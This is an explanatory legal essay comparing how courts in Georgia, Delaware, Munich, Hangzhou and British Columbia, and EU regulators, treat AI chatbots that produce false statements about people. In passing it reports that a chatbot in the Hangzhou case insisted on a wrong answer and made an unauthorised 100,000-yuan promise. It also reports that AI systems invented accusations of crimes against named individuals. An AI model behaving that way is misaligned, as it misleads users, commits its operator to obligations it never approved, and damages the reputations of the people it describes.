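Users who deliberately provoke a false statement may be liable for it themselves. In a copyright ruling published in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's public database of judgments, the Munich court held the operators of a language model responsible for infringing outputs. The court accepted that control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not when the prompt is simple. If courts applied the same reasoning to defamation, a provider would have a better defence against someone who coaxed a chatbot into making an accusation than against someone who merely asked who Clara Voss is.

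### Would a reader take it as fact?

The American radio host Mark Walters lost his case partly because nobody had believed the false statement. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The ABA Journal reported that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was untrue, and never published it.

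On 19 May 2025, Judge Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since he knew from experience that ChatGPT produces made-up information. According to the American think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he provided and had no information about the period of the lawsuit.

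This reasoning depends heavily on who is reading. Riehl was a sceptical journalist with ties to the foundation. Someone without that background who saw only the finished summary might well have believed it.

Delaware law is more favorable to plaintiffs. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google there in October 2025 over 22 outputs that its AI products had allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google does not contend that the statements are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Starbuck had not shown who received them.

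On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Judge Adams explained that the recipient of a statement need not have believed it, as long as a recipient would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck had described two people who approached him about such claims. He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call the system unreliable and then trust its count. The judge allowed the figure for now because a Delaware complaint needs only to be possibly true at this stage, but Starbuck will need better evidence later.

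The Munich court also considered people who read AI Overviews hastily. It applied the rule German courts already use for newspapers, which are liable for a false headline that people can understand without reading the article. But it refused to ban one claim that the text did not state and that readers could at most have inferred. The court treated the general accusation of scams as an opinion but banned it because it rested on a false link to other firms. It also gave this opinion less protection than a person's because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed no one's conviction.

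### What fault must the victim prove?

Victims who want a statement stopped often have less to prove than those who want money. The Munich court granted its injunction without requiring that Google be at fault, whereas damages under German law normally require at least negligence. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, but German courts impose such fines only when the company is at fault for the violation.

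The Munich court also required Google to provide evidence that damaging factual claims were true. To support the claim that the publisher did not answer its telephone, Google pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as evidence. A provider whose system faithfully summarises weak sources can therefore still lose in Germany. The publishers had to disprove the less damaging claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, and failed because their sworn statement did not address it.

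In Georgia, Walters had to prove at least negligence. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The judge answered that his argument would impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because no amount of care could protect a developer (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters presented no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge this.

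Goldman warns that a standard based on industry practice favors OpenAI, which largely sets that practice, over smaller companies. It also gives the leading companies little reason to improve together. However, an expert for a future claimant could reasonably argue that a careful provider would use an available check that removes most wrong answers about people, even if its competitors don't use it.

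The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also required fault, in a ruling reported in January 2026. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court found that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise on its own and that the company had not authorised this one.

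The Hangzhou judges declined to apply strict product liability because a chatbot's answers are a service whose accuracy the provider cannot fully control. They held that a provider must screen strictly for illegal content but must take reasonable measures against ordinary errors. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval to improve accuracy, and Liang had not shown any loss. The ruling is consistent with the duty of effort in China's Interim Measures.

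The Air Canada tribunal also applied a negligence standard, but the airline could have avoided the error much more easily, because it knew its own refund rules and could have tested the chatbot against them. A general-purpose provider rarely has such a complete and reliable source for checking what its system writes about millions of people.

### The actual-malice question

American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice" under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court ruling. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than a private person must meet to prove negligence.

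This test is poorly suited to chatbots. A newspaper editor may doubt a sentence and print it anyway, but nobody at Google reads an AI answer before it reaches the user. In the Starbuck case, the Delaware Superior Court applied the usual rule for organisations, which requires the claimant to prove eventually what the people responsible for the publication knew. The court allowed two arguments to proceed.

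Starbuck's more sensational argument is that Google deliberately built its AI to damage him. His evidence is the AI's own output describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. This is weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible confession as easily as a false biography. The judge let the argument stand only because she had to assume in Starbuck's favour whatever was possible.

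His argument about notice is stronger. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the letters identified the same false statements, and if the people responsible read them and could have acted but did not, a jury might find that they knew about the falsehoods. The letters were not before the court, so their exact contents are unclear. Google could also argue that knowing about one false answer does not mean knowing that the system will generate another, but that defence becomes less convincing if the same accusation keeps recurring.

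Walters had no such argument because he presented no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. But he too survived an early attempt to end his case, when the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). He lost 16 months later, so Starbuck's July victory is weak evidence of who will win. Starbuck's similar dispute with Meta ended in a settlement in August 2025.

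### Does a warning excuse the provider?

| Case | Warning or other means of checking | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia | Repeated warnings, which the reader knew | Helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault |
| Starbuck, Delaware | Google says that it displayed a warning | Undecided until the parties have exchanged evidence |
| AI Overviews, Munich | Links to sources, but no warning in the overview's text | No excuse |
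| Liang, Hangzhou | Warnings in several places | Helped to show reasonable care |
| Moffatt, British Columbia | A link to the correct rules | No excuse |

The Delaware judge wanted to know what the warning said, how prominent it was and whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it. These questions are sensible because a warning deep in the terms of use probably changes few readers' minds. She also noted that Google had cited no ruling on whether a general warning protects a company accused of deliberately producing falsehoods.

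In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that having to check every link would undermine the product's purpose, because the summary would then save no time. The court's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, but a summary that is usually right can still help a careful reader decide which link to open.

A warning also does little for the person the statement is about. If a chatbot tells Clara Voss's customers that she defrauded her investors and adds that it can make mistakes, some will still leave. Goldman observes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. A warning about the specific claim, such as "I found no source for this accusation", would inform readers better, but a provider that can detect the missing source could leave the accusation out.

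### What must happen after a complaint?

The Munich publishers complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked them for more information.

LG München I did not decide whether the duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had already complained. It held that after a complaint, Google must compare the overview with its sources, even if the violation isn't obvious. For ordinary search results, a search company has to act only on obvious violations.

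By the time of the judgment, the search produced a different overview with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still granted the injunction because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would display the old claims again. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, which is the usual way to avoid such an injunction in Germany.

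In the United States, a complaint matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew. Starbuck first raised the problem on X in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. She wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google argued that letters to its legal department do not show what its engineers knew. The judge would not accept that argument before the exchange of evidence, because running such a system is a team effort. A company that separates its complaints desk from the staff who can change outputs therefore takes a legal risk. In Georgia, Walters also lost any claim to punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

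### Does Section 230 cover AI output?

American internet companies have a strong defence against lawsuits over what their users write. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

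A provider could argue that its model merely rearranges text written by others in response to a user's prompt. The argument is plausible when a summary copies an accusation from a linked review, but much weaker when the system invents the accusation, because nobody else wrote it. The two politicians who wrote the law have said that it does not protect generative AI. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output can go beyond selecting other people's content and might then be unprotected.

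Neither statement binds a court, and the two cases above have not settled the matter. OpenAI won on other grounds. Google lost a motion in Delaware that rested on damages, publication and actual malice, and it assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Until appeal courts decide, the outcome may depend on how much of a disputed sentence comes from an identifiable source. A provider can show this only if it keeps records of what its system retrieved.

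### Accuracy under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and people can demand the correction or deletion of false data about themselves even if it has not damaged their reputation. Companies have no such right, so the Munich publishers could not use it. The AI Act did not help them either, since it only allows complaints to the supervisory authority.

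The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority about a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block the output, which would also have affected other information about the person.

The second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. ChatGPT had said that he murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made it easier to believe.

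By the time noyb filed the second complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story about Holmen. noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model. What OpenAI must legally correct remains unsettled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data as such, so people's rights concern the outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December and wanted regulators to examine each model individually.

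Limiting the provider's duty to outputs makes more sense for inaccuracies, because a person cares about what others read about them, and the model holds no stored sentence to delete. The argument is weaker for a model with published weights, because anyone can run it without the provider's corrections.

The board's ChatGPT taskforce had already found in May 2024 that warnings help prevent misunderstandings but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. A provider could therefore satisfy the Georgia court with a warning and still breach the GDPR.

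### Consumer law and DeepSeek's warnings

Consumer law mainly protects the user. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent information. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments, announced in January 2026, to give clearer and more immediate warnings, including in Italian and on the chat page. DeepSeek did not have to stop hallucinations, which it described as impossible to eliminate completely.

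This route is quick and suits problems that affect every user, because the authority doesn't have to examine individual answers. But the remedy is modest, and in a court that reasons like Georgia's, the new warning could even help DeepSeek defend itself against a lawsuit by someone its chatbot has defamed.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

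The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes reputational harm as such and purely financial losses. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to four false answers given to private users in the EU.

| False answer | Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose | The user is poisoned | Probably |
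| A chatbot accuses Clara Voss of fraud | She loses customers | No |
| A chatbot invents a murder conviction | The person develops diagnosed depression | Possibly |
| An airline's chatbot promises a refund | The passenger loses money | No |

Even the dosage case is complicated, because the directive's preamble treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in *Krone* that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction.

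A medical chatbot's function is to generate advice, whereas a newspaper carries advice that someone has written. If the chatbot fails at this function, it makes sense to call the software defective, even though its provider could compare its answers with that newspaper column. Courts have not yet decided whether the same applies to a general-purpose chatbot that answers a medical question.

Providers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. They may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can limit this defence. Hallucination is so well known that a provider would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the general risk.

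### What the rulings require in practice

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a few users that Clara Voss defrauded her investors. Voss is not a public figure. The provider displays a general warning, follows common industry practice and has not received a complaint.

Under the Munich reasoning, she could probably obtain an injunction if the statement counts as the provider's own, though the court left partly open whether a provider must check statements before receiving a complaint. In Georgia, she would struggle to show negligence, and she might lose at once if the users doubted the claim. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, she would have to prove both fault and harm. Her position would improve in all three places if she complained with evidence and the claim reappeared, because the provider would have had a specific opportunity to prevent it.

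| Ruling | What a provider or deployer should do |
|---|---|
| Munich | Compare disputed text with its sources, check whether they are reliable, and prevent repetition |
| Hamburg | Treat posts on the chatbot's own account as company statements |
| Georgia | Warn users clearly and keep evidence of efforts to reduce errors |
| Delaware, so far | Send complaints to staff who can act, and record what they did |
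| Hangzhou | Screen illegal content, display warnings and use common methods to improve accuracy |
| British Columbia | Test the chatbot against the company's own rules |

An international provider can follow all of these steps without conflict. The greatest practical difference concerns claims with weak sources. An American provider has little reason to remove a disputed accusation that accurately reflects several customer reviews, while a provider in Germany may have to prove the accusation or remove it.

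### Should providers be liable without fault?

The case for strict liability is that the provider chooses the model, the filters and the amount of testing, and earns money from the service. The person defamed may never have used the service and cannot see how it works, so proving carelessness is expensive. A provider that must pay for every harmful falsehood has a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further. He would accept some AI services becoming unprofitable because, in his view, the law doesn't have to accommodate systems that are fundamentally untrustworthy.

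The main objection to strict liability is that the provider pays for the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an answer about a named person is worth five cents to the user and earns the provider one cent. If one such answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation that causes €200 of damage, the expected harm is two cents per answer. Answering does more good than harm, but a strictly liable provider would lose an average of one cent per answer and stop. Without any liability, the same provider would continue even if the expected harm rose to ten cents.

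Providers would probably first stop answering questions about people with common names or a disputed past, where errors are most likely and most expensive. Some of those answers matter a great deal, for instance to a voter who asks about a candidate's conviction. Grünecker warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Moody adds that Google could switch off its overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company has no product without its answers.

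There is little evidence so far that liability would lead providers to withhold answers. In the Munich case, Google claimed that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this. The overview that later replaced the disputed one still answered the question and distinguished the publisher from the dubious firm. This shows that a provider can comply without withholding an answer, though one corrected answer does not show that it could do the same for millions of people.

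Much of the disagreement disappears if courts treat orders to stop repeating a falsehood separately from compensation for it. An order to stop repeating a specific false claim places little burden on a provider and doesn't affect other answers about the person, so requiring fault would mostly delay the correction. Requiring compensation for every first error gives providers a much stronger incentive to avoid whole subjects. German law already makes this distinction. American law could not easily adopt strict liability for damages, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers and broadcasters who defame private individuals. It is still unclear whether a company can claim the same protection for text that nobody wrote or approved.
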